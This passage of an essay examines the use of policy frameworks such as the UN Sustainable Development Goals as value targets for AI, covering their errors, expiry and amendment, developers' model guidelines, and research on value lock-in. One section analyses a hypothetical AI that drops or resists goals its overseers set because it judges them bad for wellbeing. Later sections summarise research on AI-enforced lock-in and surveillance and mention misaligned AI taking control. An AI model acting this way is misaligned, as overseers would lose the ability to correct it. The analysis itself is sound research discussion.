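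Critics of the doctrine argue that governments agreed to the words as people understood them at the time, and that judges who change the meaning bind governments to something they never accepted. In *Johnston v. Ireland* (1986), the European Court itself refused to read a right to divorce into the Convention because the drafters had deliberately left it out. Judges also cannot delete offensive wording, so the Convention still lists "vagrants" and "alcoholics" among the people a state may detain, although the Court has limited when it may do so.

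### How common such errors are

A list of failures doesn't show how common they are, because anyone who looks for agreed texts that later generations rejected will find some. A fair estimate would require taking all the agreed texts of a period and counting how many contain a serious error, by a standard set in advance, and nobody seems to have done this.

The ILO's review of its own standards is a partial substitute, because it covers good texts as well as bad ones. The slides from December 2025 list 48 conventions as outdated, in addition to those the ILO has already abolished. That is a quarter of the 192 conventions it has numbered. Most of the 48, such as those on the certification of ships' cooks and on working hours in glass-bottle factories, are outdated for undramatic reasons. Convention 107 is the clearest moral error on the list. By this count, serious moral errors are much rarer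 than ordinary obsolescence.

But the count probably misses some cases, because a technical convention can contain a moral judgement. In 1919, for example, an ILO convention set the minimum age for industrial work at 14 but let Indian factories employ children of 12. It is on the outdated list, but nothing there distinguishes it from the convention on ships' cooks. Other texts are not yet on the list. A 1948 ILO convention barred women from most night work in industry, and VVGNLI lists it as in force in India. The ILO had not classified it as outdated by December 2025, and scheduled a review of night work by women for September 2026.

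The correction times are also biased, because the table can include an error only after someone has corrected it. If a text from 1950 contains a mistake that people will recognise in 2060, its correction time would be 110 years, but nobody can include it yet. We therefore can't tell from the range of 32 to 84 years how long the slowest corrections take. All four corrections took more than twice as long as the 15 years the SDGs cover, so an error of this kind in the SDGs could easily outlast them and pass into whatever replaces them.

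The cases may be more useful as a guide to where errors occur, since in all four the text affected people who took little part in writing it. Adding their votes made a visible difference in 1960, and indigenous representatives at least had a voice in 1986. A developer judging whether a framework is safe to use could therefore ask which of the people it affects had no part in writing it. The SDGs do better than the older texts on this test because former colonies took part as full members and several million people answered a UN survey about priorities, although future generations and animals could not take part.

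### Wrong statements and omissions

A document can include a wrong provision or omit a needed one, and the two errors affect an AI differently. Convention 107 told governments to integrate indigenous peoples. An AI following it would have pursued a mistaken aim, but critics could have pointed to the article responsible. When the error is an omission, critics have no article to point to. The Universal Declaration doesn't mention sexual orientation, for instance, and a reader in 1948 would hardly have noticed.

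Omissions are harmless if the AI gets guidance from elsewhere, but they become dangerous when developers treat the text as a complete list of what matters, because anything missing then has a weight of zero. Suppose a ministry's AI compares two egg farms that want a grant. They would produce the same number of eggs, but one is 3% cheaper because it keeps its hens in cages. If the AI counts only the SDGs, it will choose the farm with cages, even though the saving is tiny, because it gives the hens' welfare no weight.

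Omissions are easier to correct than wrong statements in one respect, since governments can add a goal without admitting that the existing ones were wrong. But omissions are harder to detect, and interpretation helps less, as the divorce case shows. They may also last longer because opponents have no text to attack, whereas the drafters of 1957 had put their view of indigenous peoples in writing.

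### Alleged errors in the SDGs

Critics have argued in print that the SDGs also contain errors and omissions. All of these alleged flaws are disputed, and future generations may think the critics were wrong.

Animal welfare is the most obvious omission from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Two of the goals cover life in the sea and on land, but their targets protect species, habitats and fish stocks and do little for individual animals. Sentientism, a website that argues for moral concern for every being capable of feeling, collects several academic proposals for change. Ingrid Visseren-Hamakers would add an eighteenth goal on animal health, welfare and rights. Olle Torpman and Helena Röcklinsberg would instead include animals' interests in the existing 17.

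Defenders can reply that the SDGs are a plan for human development, and that governments trying to end hunger may reasonably put people first. That is a fair defence of the document, but a weaker defence of using it as an AI's only source of values. If later generations see factory farming as a great wrong, the SDGs' omission of animal welfare will look much worse than anything in Convention 107, because factory farming affects billions of animals.

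Target 8.1, which calls for sustained economic growth per person and growth in gross domestic product of at least 7% a year in the least developed countries, may be wrong. The anthropologist Jason Hickel argued in 2019 that the growth Goal 8 calls for is incompatible with the SDGs' own environmental aims, because the world can't cut its use of resources fast enough while its economy keeps expanding. Many economists disagree. They expect technology to separate growth from environmental damage, which is the aim of target 8.4, and they point out that the 7% figure applies only to countries where growth has been one of the main ways out of poverty. Much of this dispute is about facts, so evidence may settle it sooner than moral argument could. Ziesche's doubts about full employment, target 8.5, are also largely about facts.

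The third candidate, like the WHO's diagnosis, concerns sexual orientation. Target 10.2 of the SDGs calls for the inclusion of everyone, "irrespective of age, sex, disability, race, ethnicity, origin, religion or economic or other status". Sexual orientation isn't on the list, an omission that Elizabeth Mills, a researcher in development studies, criticised in a 2015 report. Someone could read it into "other status", as human rights bodies have done with similar phrases, but many governments would reject that reading and would not have agreed to the explicit words. An AI asked whether a housing programme should cover gay couples would have to choose a reading, and it could claim to be following the SDGs either way.

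## Whether expiry dates and amendment rules keep a value target current

The SDGs expire at the end of 2030, which will give governments a chance to correct any of these flaws that critics are right about. Governments have replaced an expiring list once before, when the SDGs took over from the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) in 2015, and the new list was better in several ways. But nobody then had to work out what the change meant for AI systems that had learned the old goals.

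### From eight goals to seventeen

World leaders adopted a declaration on poverty, peace, human rights and the environment at a UN summit in 2000. A year later, experts from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the UN Development Programme and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, turned it into eight goals for 2015. In *What do the 2015 SDG negotiations teach us for a beyond-2030 framework?*, Von Haaren and Berger (2026) report critics' objections that only low- and middle-income countries had to meet the goals, and that many were slow to act on a list a few experts had written for them. Critics also thought the goals dealt with the symptoms of poverty and neglected its causes.

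Governments made one notable amendment before the MDGs expired. After a summit in 2005, the UN added targets on reproductive health, which the experts had left out, and on employment, HIV treatment and biodiversity. The new targets took effect in 2008, but the eight goals stayed the same.

Expiry brought a much larger change. In 2010, the General Assembly set up a process to plan for the years after 2015, and UN bodies and development experts began work on a fairly traditional successor. Colombia promoted a rival list that would cover the environment as well as poverty and apply to every country. At a 2012 conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed to develop that list. The two efforts eventually merged, but most of the result came from the rival list.

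When the SDGs replaced the MDGs, an AI trained on the MDGs would have needed substantially different goals as well as a new deadline. A system used by the British government would have learned to treat poverty as a problem in other countries, but under the SDGs, poverty in Glasgow counts too. The system would also have had to learn a goal on climate change and to treat economic growth as an aim, which it was not under the MDGs. Critics now call the growth aim a mistake, so replacing a list can introduce an alleged error as well as remove one.

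The deadline was useful because it made governments meet, and this time the countries that had been given the first list helped write the second. Without it, UN officials could have kept adding individual targets. But this is a single case, and von Haaren and Berger expect the next talks to be harder because governments trust each other less than they did in 2015.

### The targets dated 2020

Since 2015, governments have changed how they measure the SDGs but not the wording of the 17 goals and 169 targets. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly adopted the indicators on 6 July 2017, 18 months after the Goals took effect. UN statisticians have since fully reviewed the indicators twice, in 2020, when they made 36 major changes, and in 2025.

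The World Bank has raised its poverty line from the $1.25 a day in target 1.1 to $1.90 in 2015, $2.15 in 2022 and $3.00 in 2025. The last revision increased its estimate of how many people were extremely poor in 2022 by about 125 million. An AI that still used the $1.25 line would not count most of them.

Twenty-one of the targets had a 2020 deadline, including target 3.6, which was to halve road deaths and injuries. Governments missed it by a wide margin. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.19 million people died on the roads in 2021, about 5% fewer than in 2010. The death rate, which is the official indicator, fell further, by 16%, because the population grew.

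In August 2020, four months before the deadline for target 3.6, the General Assembly declared 2021 to 2030 a second Decade of Action for Road Safety, with the aim of cutting deaths and injuries by at least half by 2030. Half of the 2010 death toll would have been about 625,000 a year, and half of the 2021 toll is about 595,000, so governments in effect kept their aim and gave themselves ten more years. They did this in a separate resolution and left target 3.6 unchanged, including its 2020 deadline.

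Target 14.5 of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) called on governments to protect at least 10% of coastal and marine areas by 2020. In December 2022, governments agreed to raise this to 30% by 2030 in the Kunming-Montreal framework, a global agreement on biodiversity. An AI that relied only on the SDGs would tell a country protecting 12% of its waters that it had protected enough.

Governments replace lapsed targets fairly sensibly, but a developer who trains an AI on the SDGs has to look for the replacements outside them. Someone also has to decide which later texts count. The road safety resolution is an easy case because it came from the same Assembly that adopted the SDGs and covers the same aim as the lapsed target. The Kunming-Montreal framework belongs to a treaty that the United States never joined, so a developer who added it to the SDGs would be accepting a framework that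 not every government had accepted.

### Progress, and talks about a successor

The United Nations published *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) on 7 July. Of the 139 targets with trend data, 36% were on track or making moderate progress, 49% were advancing too slowly, and 15% had fallen below their 2015 level. The other 30 targets had too little data to assess. In its *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), the Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN) estimates that only 16.5% of targets are on track, a lower figure partly because the UN's 36% includes moderate progress. SDSN expects the world to achieve none of the 17 goals by 2030.

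As of late 2026, governments have agreed when to start discussing a successor to the SDGs, but not what it should be. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, they invited the UN's forum on the SDGs to consider the question in September 2027. Kosolapova and Wagner, of the news service SDG Knowledge Hub, expect the official discussion to open at that summit and a new strategy to begin on 1 January 2031. Von Haaren and Berger describe three possible outcomes. Governments could extend the deadline for the existing goals, negotiate a new or adapted framework, or fail to agree on a joint successor, which would leave either no framework or several competing ones.

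The timetable is tight. Governments took a little over three years to get from the 2012 conference to the SDGs, and supporters had spent a year and a half before that on preparation. At the same pace, a process starting in September 2027 would produce a new text at the very end of 2030. If the indicators again took 18 months longer, an AI that measured success by them would have no official measure until the middle of 2032.

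Poor progress could make an extension more likely. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Why the SDG Report 2026 Is the Most Urgent Wake-Up Call* (2026), the economist Jeffrey Sachs, SDSN's president, wants the next era to focus on implementation, finance and effective government. The article interprets this as a move away from revising targets or adding new ones. That would be reasonable if the aims are right and governments have merely been slow, but it would also keep the values of 2015 in place for longer because governments had failed to meet the goals. Von Haaren and Berger think success makes a follow-up agenda more likely, so failure could instead leave the SDGs without a successor.

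### The ministry's system on 1 January 2031

Suppose the ministry's system is comparing two programmes in 2029. Cash grants would lift 10,000 people out of extreme poverty within a year. An irrigation scheme would lift out 30,000 people, but only after seven years. A system that follows target 1.1, with its 2030 deadline, ranks the grants higher because the irrigation scheme will have lifted no one out of extreme poverty by then.

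Suppose officials give the AI the same choice on 1 January 2031. The 2030 deadline has passed, so a system that reads the target literally gives both programmes a score of zero. If governments have extended the deadline to 2040, the irrigation scheme scores higher, which reverses the earlier ranking even though nobody's view of poverty has changed. Deadlines affect how an AI weighs present benefits against future ones, so a developer who deleted them would also be making a decision about values.

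What the system should do depends on what governments have agreed.

| Outcome of the talks | What the system should do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Keep the aims, adopt the new deadline and rank current proposals again | Any errors of 2015 last as long as the extension |
| Revision of some goals | Adopt the revised goals and keep the others | It counts the old and new versions of a goal twice |
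| Replacement | Use the new list for new proposals, and ask officials about projects already under way | Older systems go on using the SDGs |
| No successor | Tell officials that the goals have expired and ask which aims to use | Nobody answers, and it carries on as before |

The hardest case is when the goals expire without a successor. If the system stopped, a ministry that relied on it to allocate vaccines might have no other method ready, but if it carried on, the 2015 goals would stay in force without anyone having chosen to keep them. It could instead continue for a limited period, perhaps a year, and mark every ranking as based on expired goals while the minister decided what should replace them. The developer would have to build this in before 2031, and the ministry would have to name someone to make the decision.

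If two groups of countries adopted competing frameworks, one centred on growth and the other on the environment, a developer who sold to both could give each customer its own government's framework. That would respect their disagreement, but the developer could no longer claim to use the whole world's values, which was the SDGs' main attraction.

### An expired text and an old model

Even a perfect successor framework would not change any AI by itself. Models are retired on a separate schedule, and commercial models currently have much shorter lifetimes than policy frameworks. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of company announcements, gives the model's planned retirement date from chat as 23 December, less than six months later. At this rate, about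 thirty models could follow one another during the SDGs' fifteen years.

Such rapid replacement gives a developer many opportunities to update an AI's values, so a chatbot is less likely to follow a long-expired text than it might seem. But models can remain in use after they leave a company's main product. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, businesses that used the model through OpenAI's programming interface kept their access. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, which other organisations can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI cannot retire those copies, so a ministry that installed one in 2025 could still be using it in 2031.

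A new model may also have old values. A developer who trains each model on the same guidelines, or on the judgements of the model before it, can replace thirty models without updating their values. Guidelines can also change before the models do. OpenAI publishes its guidelines for models in the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training may lag behind the text, which usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI revised the document that October, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

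One way to reduce the problem is to put the goals in the instructions a system receives each time it runs, rather than in its training. Officials could then swap the SDGs for their successor in an afternoon. But training would still influence how the model interpreted the new goals, and a model trained for years to favour full employment might go on favouring it. After the swap, the ministry would need to retest the system on old proposals to see whether the rankings had changed where they should.

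### Expiry, review and amendment

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after about 19 years, the length of a generation he had calculated from mortality tables. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions and private interests can block repeal. With an expiry date, a law stays in force only if its supporters win a vote to renew it.

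Madison replied that a government which lapsed at regular intervals would lose people's respect, and that there might be a dangerous gap before a new one took over. The ministry in January 2031 would face a small version of that gap. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider the content. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

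Unlike an expiry date, a scheduled review leaves no gap, because the old text stays in force until people agree on a change. But this also means an outdated text can stay in force if they never agree. The United Nations Charter provided for a vote after ten years on holding a conference to review it. In 1955, the General Assembly decided to hold one "at an appropriate time", and it never has. Even when a review happens, the reviewers may miss the error, as they did in the three revisions of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases that kept homosexuality as a disorder.

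Requiring a supermajority for amendments protects a text from short-lived shifts in opinion, but it can also keep obsolete provisions in place. Amending the UN Charter requires approval by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Governments have amended it only three times, mainly to enlarge two of the UN's councils. The Charter still contains provisions about "enemy states", the countries that fought against the Allies in the Second World War, although world leaders resolved in 2005 to delete them. An AI that followed the Charter to the letter would need a separate instruction to disregard these provisions, which almost every government considers obsolete.

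The SDGs should in principle be easy to amend, since the General Assembly adopted them in an ordinary resolution and could pass another at any session. In 2025, 154 states voted to reaffirm the 2030 Agenda, enough to meet even a two-thirds rule. But the Goals were a bargain, and governments hesitate to reopen one target because that would invite others to reopen the rest. The expiry date is more valuable because this fear of losing the Goals is the practical obstacle to changing them before 2030, whereas expiry reopens all of them at once.

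### A permanent core

A developer could also make part of a value target permanent and leave the rest open to change. Ziesche proposes this for the SDGs. The AI would pursue human wellbeing for its own sake, as a terminal value. It would pursue the SDGs as instrumental values, meaning as means to wellbeing, and people could replace those goals in 2030.

This would help in January 2031 if the SDGs had no successor, because the system could still compare the cash grants with the irrigation scheme by asking which would do more for people's lives. A core also limits the damage from a bad revision, since an AI that cared about human wellbeing would have a reason to object to a goal that made people miserable.

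A fixed core with a changeable part would have done little to prevent past errors. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant declared the wellbeing of colonised peoples to be an aim, and Convention 107 was written in the belief that integration would benefit indigenous peoples. An AI with wellbeing as its core and either text as its changeable part would probably have found no conflict between them, because both texts accepted that wellbeing mattered. Their errors concerned what wellbeing required and who was entitled to judge it.

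A developer could try to prevent this by defining wellbeing more exactly. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in things such as friendship and knowledge that are good for people whether or not they want them. If the developer made one of these definitions permanent, it could not correct a mistake. If it left the word vague, whoever interpreted the word could change the AI's values without a formal amendment.

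The word "human" in the permanent core may be a bigger problem. Governments might add a goal on animal welfare in 2031, but Ziesche's AI could accept it only as a means to human wellbeing. In the choice between the two egg farms, it would still favour cages if they were slightly cheaper and people didn't mind how the hens lived. If later generations decide that animals matter for their own sake, amending the changeable goals would not make the AI act on that view, because the core overrides those goals.

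The core also makes it hard to build what Ziesche wants, an AI that accepts new goals from people but doesn't change its goals by itself. An AI with this core follows people's decisions about targets only when it agrees with them. Suppose governments keep the target of full employment after 2030, but the system concludes that people would be happier if they worked less. Since the target is only a means to wellbeing, the system has a reason to stop pursuing it. Its terminal value hasn't changed, but from the ministry's point of view it has dropped one of its goals without permission. If governments instead abolish the target and the system thinks this will make people unhappy, it has a reason to resist the change.

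Ziesche suggests that the AI might advise people on which goals to change, which is a partial answer. The system could tell officials that the employment target was doing harm, but keep pursuing it until they decided otherwise. The officials' authority would then rank above the system's judgement about wellbeing, so the permanent core would in effect be a rule about who decides.

OpenAI has adopted something like that rule. It regards benefiting humanity as the company's goal and doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The models are supposed to follow a chain of command, which determines whose instructions prevail when OpenAI, developers and users disagree. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a position in between. In its January 2026 announcement, it said it wanted Claude to act on good values, but gave priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight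 "during the current phase of development". It gave no date for the end of that phase. Either approach makes an AI easier to correct than Ziesche's would. But people can also use their authority to make the AI's values worse, and it would have less reason to resist them.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic change their texts

OpenAI (2024) published a first draft of the Model Spec on 8 May 2024. Its release notes record updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made the fifth update in less than fourteen months, reorganising the document around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend.

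Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. Outsiders can send comments. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. This is more consultation than most companies attempt, but respondents had no vote. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct the model.

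The 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude was a list of principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (Fortune, 2026). On 21 January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with *Claude's Constitution*, a much longer document by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) that credits several Claude models as co-authors. Experts in law, psychology and other fields also helped, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Anthropic describes the constitution on its website as the final authority on its vision for Claude.

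Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it predicts that parts of its thinking will look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". This is unusually frank for a document of this kind, but it promises revision without setting out a procedure. Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to commit to consulting Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say so publicly if it overrides either of them. That is less demanding than the rule for amending the American constitution, which requires the consent of three-quarters of the states.

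| Text | Who decides on changes | Changes so far | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDGs | UN General Assembly | None to goals or targets since 2015; two full reviews of the indicators | Every member state has a vote |
| Model Spec | OpenAI | Five updates from September 2025 to October 2026 | Comments and surveys |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic | New text in January 2026 in place of the 2023 list | Outside experts advised |

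Anthropic changed how it used the Universal Declaration between 2023 and 2026, although the text itself stayed the same. Governments' rules for amending a text don't bind a company that has adopted it voluntarily, and the company can drop the text or keep using an old version. The developer's own amendment rules therefore matter most for an AI, unless a law or contract requires otherwise.

### Too easy and too hard

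OpenAI wants the Model Spec to evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target", but its October 2026 revision lowered the authority of a principle it had added in September 2025. The principle says that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions, for example by preferring reversible steps. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi notes that it moved from the root level, which users cannot override, to a level at which they can. He regrets the change, though he reports that Claude Opus thought it made no practical difference because of what users could already do. Infobae adds that the new version gives clearer guidance on authorisation. The change may well be harmless, but OpenAI was able to add a safeguard at its highest level and lower it about a year later without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

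Suppose a text may contain one particular moral error and is reviewed every five years. Under an easy amendment rule, each review has a 25% chance of removing the error if it is there and a 5% chance of adding it if it isn't. Under a hard rule, such as a supermajority, the chances are 10% and 1%. If a is the chance of removing the error and b the chance of adding it, the average wait for a correction is 1/a reviews, and in the long run the text contains the error b/(a + b) of the time.

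| | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a correction | 20 years | 50 years |
| Share of the time with the error, in the long run | 17% | 9% |

The hard rule looks better in the long run because it blocks bad changes more effectively than good ones. But if the text contains the error from the start, it is more likely to be free of it under the easy rule until about the twenty-second review, more than a century later. If the text starts without the error, the hard rule is better throughout. People who think the SDGs probably contain a serious mistake should therefore want them to be easy to amend, while those who think the list is sound have a reason to protect it.

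These percentages are invented, and real reviews are not independent of one another. A review has almost no chance of removing an error that hardly anyone recognises, so more frequent reviews would not have helped much with the classification of homosexuality in the 1950s. The chance of adding an error also depends on who can amend the text. A company under pressure from investors or a government might be as likely to add the error as to remove it, and then the text would contain the error half the time.

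Different parts of a value target should have different amendment rules. Statisticians can update a poverty line without a vote of the General Assembly, and a ministry should be able to suspend a harmful target quickly, since a suspension is easy to reverse. Changing the aim should require a wider vote. Protections for people who had no part in writing the text should be easier to add than to remove, because when agreed texts went badly wrong, the people harmed had usually been absent from the drafting.

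How well such a scheme works depends on the rules for moving provisions between levels. If a company needs only its own approval to move a safeguard out of the level that users cannot override, that level does not protect the safeguard from the company.

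## Whether AI makes a framework harder to change than a treaty

Building a policy framework into an AI could make the framework easier to change, as long as the company can rewrite the AI's values without outside approval. The argument that AI will make values much harder to change is about systems more capable than today's, which could remove the pressures that forced past institutions to change.

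Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the fullest version of this argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but nothing smarter.

### Why institutions have changed

When rulers die, their successors often have different ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan considers this by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Rulers' deaths may matter less elsewhere. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. In democracies, younger voters gradually replace older ones.

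Outsiders also end regimes, either by invading them or by showing that life is better elsewhere. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost the war. According to Caplan, Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. New technology can also spread new values, as the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Many rebellions succeed because soldiers join them or decline to stop them.

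Some of these pressures helped correct agreed texts. For example, wars and independence movements broke up the empires behind the League of Nations' idea of tutelage.

Advanced AI could remove all of these sources of change. AI systems don't age, and a regime that used them as soldiers and officials wouldn't depend on people who might refuse an order. A world government would have no foreign rivals. New inventions would stop disrupting society once it had made all the major ones. Well before then, a coalition that was far ahead technologically would be hard to overtake. A world government is a large assumption, though Finnveden and colleagues claim only that one could exist if enough of the world wanted it.

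### Preserving a goal exactly

Writing preserves people's words but only some of what they meant. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. With AGI, people could store a mind that had spent a long time learning a goal and discussing difficult cases with those who set it. Officials could consult a fresh copy whenever a new problem arose.

Suppose governments had done this with the SDGs in 2015. In 2060, when machines do most paid work, an official asks whether target 8.5 still requires full employment. The official could use the stored AI to work out what the 2015 delegates would probably have concluded from the facts of 2060, so the text would be much less likely to become obsolete for lack of detail.

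But requiring interpreters to consult a faithful AI copy of a text's drafters would also remove one way people have corrected bad texts, which is to reinterpret them. In 1971, the International Court of Justice read the "sacred trust" in the League Covenant as pointing towards independence for Namibia. If the judges had been required to consult a faithful copy of the 1919 drafters, its answers would probably have contradicted that reading.

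Hardware errors are the easiest threat to deal with. If a stored digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, taking the majority of three copies gives the wrong answer about three times in a million, and taking the majority of five does so about once in 100 million. This assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. An earthquake could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would keep others elsewhere. Repeating each step of a calculation on several machines protects the calculation in the same way. The extra work is manageable, since the total for a calculation of w steps grows in proportion to w log w.

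Error correction can't protect an AI's values from what it learns. An AI that governs people has to keep learning about the world, and this might change its values, as it does people's, even without a hardware fault. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could limit this drift by frequently resetting its AIs to a tested state and having less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies and give them the arguments in different orders. If the copies disagreed, it could pick a tolerable option and keep its AIs away from the subject afterwards. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical inquiry.

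Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that these precautions would block legitimate changes as well as faults. An AI might, for example, be given the values of Convention 107, the 1957 treaty that sought to integrate indigenous peoples. If one copy came to think that these peoples should decide their own future, the copies supervising it would detect a departure from the original goal and reset that copy.

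### Enforcing it

An AI with a perfectly preserved goal doesn't prevent change if people can switch it off. Finnveden and colleagues therefore consider a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power and as many loyal AI systems as it needs. Such an institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips that together did about as much computing as a human brain cost around $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall. If AI systems greatly outnumbered people, watching everyone would take a small share of the economy.

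They doubt that an institution would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle in space. Its loyal AIs would keep it running, so it could probably let people criticise it freely. They are least certain about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do more damage where power is highly centralised.

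### What is feasible and what is likely

Lock-in requires alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for advanced AI, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only an easier version. The AI would not need to be smarter than a person, and its values could differ slightly from its makers'. It could also be slow and expensive, since a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI to end up in control, which would not make values easier to correct.

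They conclude that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. They are confident that it could preserve information and fend off threats, but less confident about alignment and drift. They give at least a 20% chance that a society lasting a trillion years is feasible.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that people could do this with AGI. They don't predict that anyone will, and they accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose a goal they couldn't later change. They define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the future. They admit that this definition doesn't distinguish a society that made a rash decision from a thoughtful one that remains open to persuasion but is unlikely to change its mind.

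Agreement seems to be the hardest step, since governments struggle to agree even on a declaration about the SDGs. Finnveden and colleagues also consider it a much bigger obstacle than cost. They speculate that AI could make agreement easier, because a government that doubts its rivals' promises might sign a treaty that an AI would enforce. The same enforcement would make the treaty harder to leave. An AI with control of the army could stop a government from ignoring Convention 107, which the ILO can't do.

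An AI could protect a rule for revising a goal as firmly as it protects the goal itself. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. If an AI enforced the SDGs only until the General Assembly voted otherwise, they would be as easy to change as they are now, and no single powerful government could block a change by force.

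### From ten years of power to permanent power

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that leaders could achieve lock-in in stages, without starting from a perfect institution. For example, a world government that expects to stay in power for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

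The argument depends on each stage being very likely to succeed. Five stages, ranging from 10 to 160 years, would total 310 years. If each had a 95% chance of success, the government would have a 77% chance of lasting that long. If each had an 80% chance, the government's chance would fall to about one in three. Many past rulers expected to last and didn't, although they did not have AGI.

MacAskill also thinks people may lose one of the main sources of moral progress, which is that children don't inherit all their parents' values. After AGI, most new minds would probably be AI systems, and their makers could choose the AIs' values. A dictator wouldn't need to watch subjects who had been designed to support him. A democracy could also lose this source of progress if each generation gave its AIs, and perhaps its children, the moral views of the day.

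MacAskill isn't certain that any of this will happen. He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. MacAskill and Assadi develop the case further in *Beyond existential risk* (2026). In *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of that paper, they say that lasting lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They include the values that developers give the first transformative AI systems among the early choices that could have permanent effects. They suggest putting reauthorisation clauses in major treaties, so that a treaty would lapse unless governments renewed it.

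MacAskill doesn't think people should use this opportunity to make a good list of values permanent. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, he argued against aiming for a specific utopia because today's best guesses may contain errors that nobody can yet see. His argument applies to the SDGs even if every government still supports them in 2030.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's 2022 book, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI will suddenly take over the world and complains that MacAskill doesn't show how other scenarios could lead to lock-in. The later essay partly answers this complaint by describing treaties and coalitions as well as a single power. Hanson adds that even a dominant power would meet alien competitors in about a billion years. This is an objection to the claim that lock-in could last forever, but a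 text could still go uncorrected for a lifetime.

### Lock-in that nobody intends

People could also become stuck with a set of ideas without a dictator or any enforcement. Qiu and colleagues propose that chatbots learn what people believe, repeat it to them with apparent authority, and then learn from the people they have influenced. They predict that this feedback will make a whole population confident in false beliefs that are hard to correct with contrary evidence.

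Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how many deaths a road closure would prevent. At each step, everyone makes a slightly inaccurate measurement. People combine their measurements with the AI's latest estimate and report the results to the AI, which combines the reports into a new estimate. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the next round of reports spreads the mistake.

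The outcome depends on two levels of trust. The AI gives each person's report a weight of λ₁ compared with its own evidence, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂. The population locks in a false estimate if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and one AI, this happens when both weights are above 0.1. Each round trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the influence of old evidence by the quantity on the left. If that quantity is 1.1, the influence of the earliest measurements grows 117-fold in 50 round trips, so their chance errors outweigh everything people learn later. If it is 0.9, that influence falls to about 0.5% of its original size, and people reach the truth.

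In this model, lock-in therefore requires both a feedback loop and too much trust. It also occurs in a version where trust varies, if trust changes slowly and stays high enough, but people who noticed the double counting could escape by relying on the AI less. Qiu and colleagues point out that people may also give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group, so a chatbot with millions of users won't necessarily cross the threshold. Fact-checking and any knowledge an AI gets from sources other than people also help prevent lock-in.

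The model also assumes there is a right answer and that people keep collecting evidence about it. These assumptions suit a question about road deaths better than one about the moral importance of hens, where it is unclear what would count as a measurement.

### Simulated people and real users

Qiu and colleagues simulated how this might happen when people express their opinions in words. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people started with opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and issued a summary, and the people revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust the authority.

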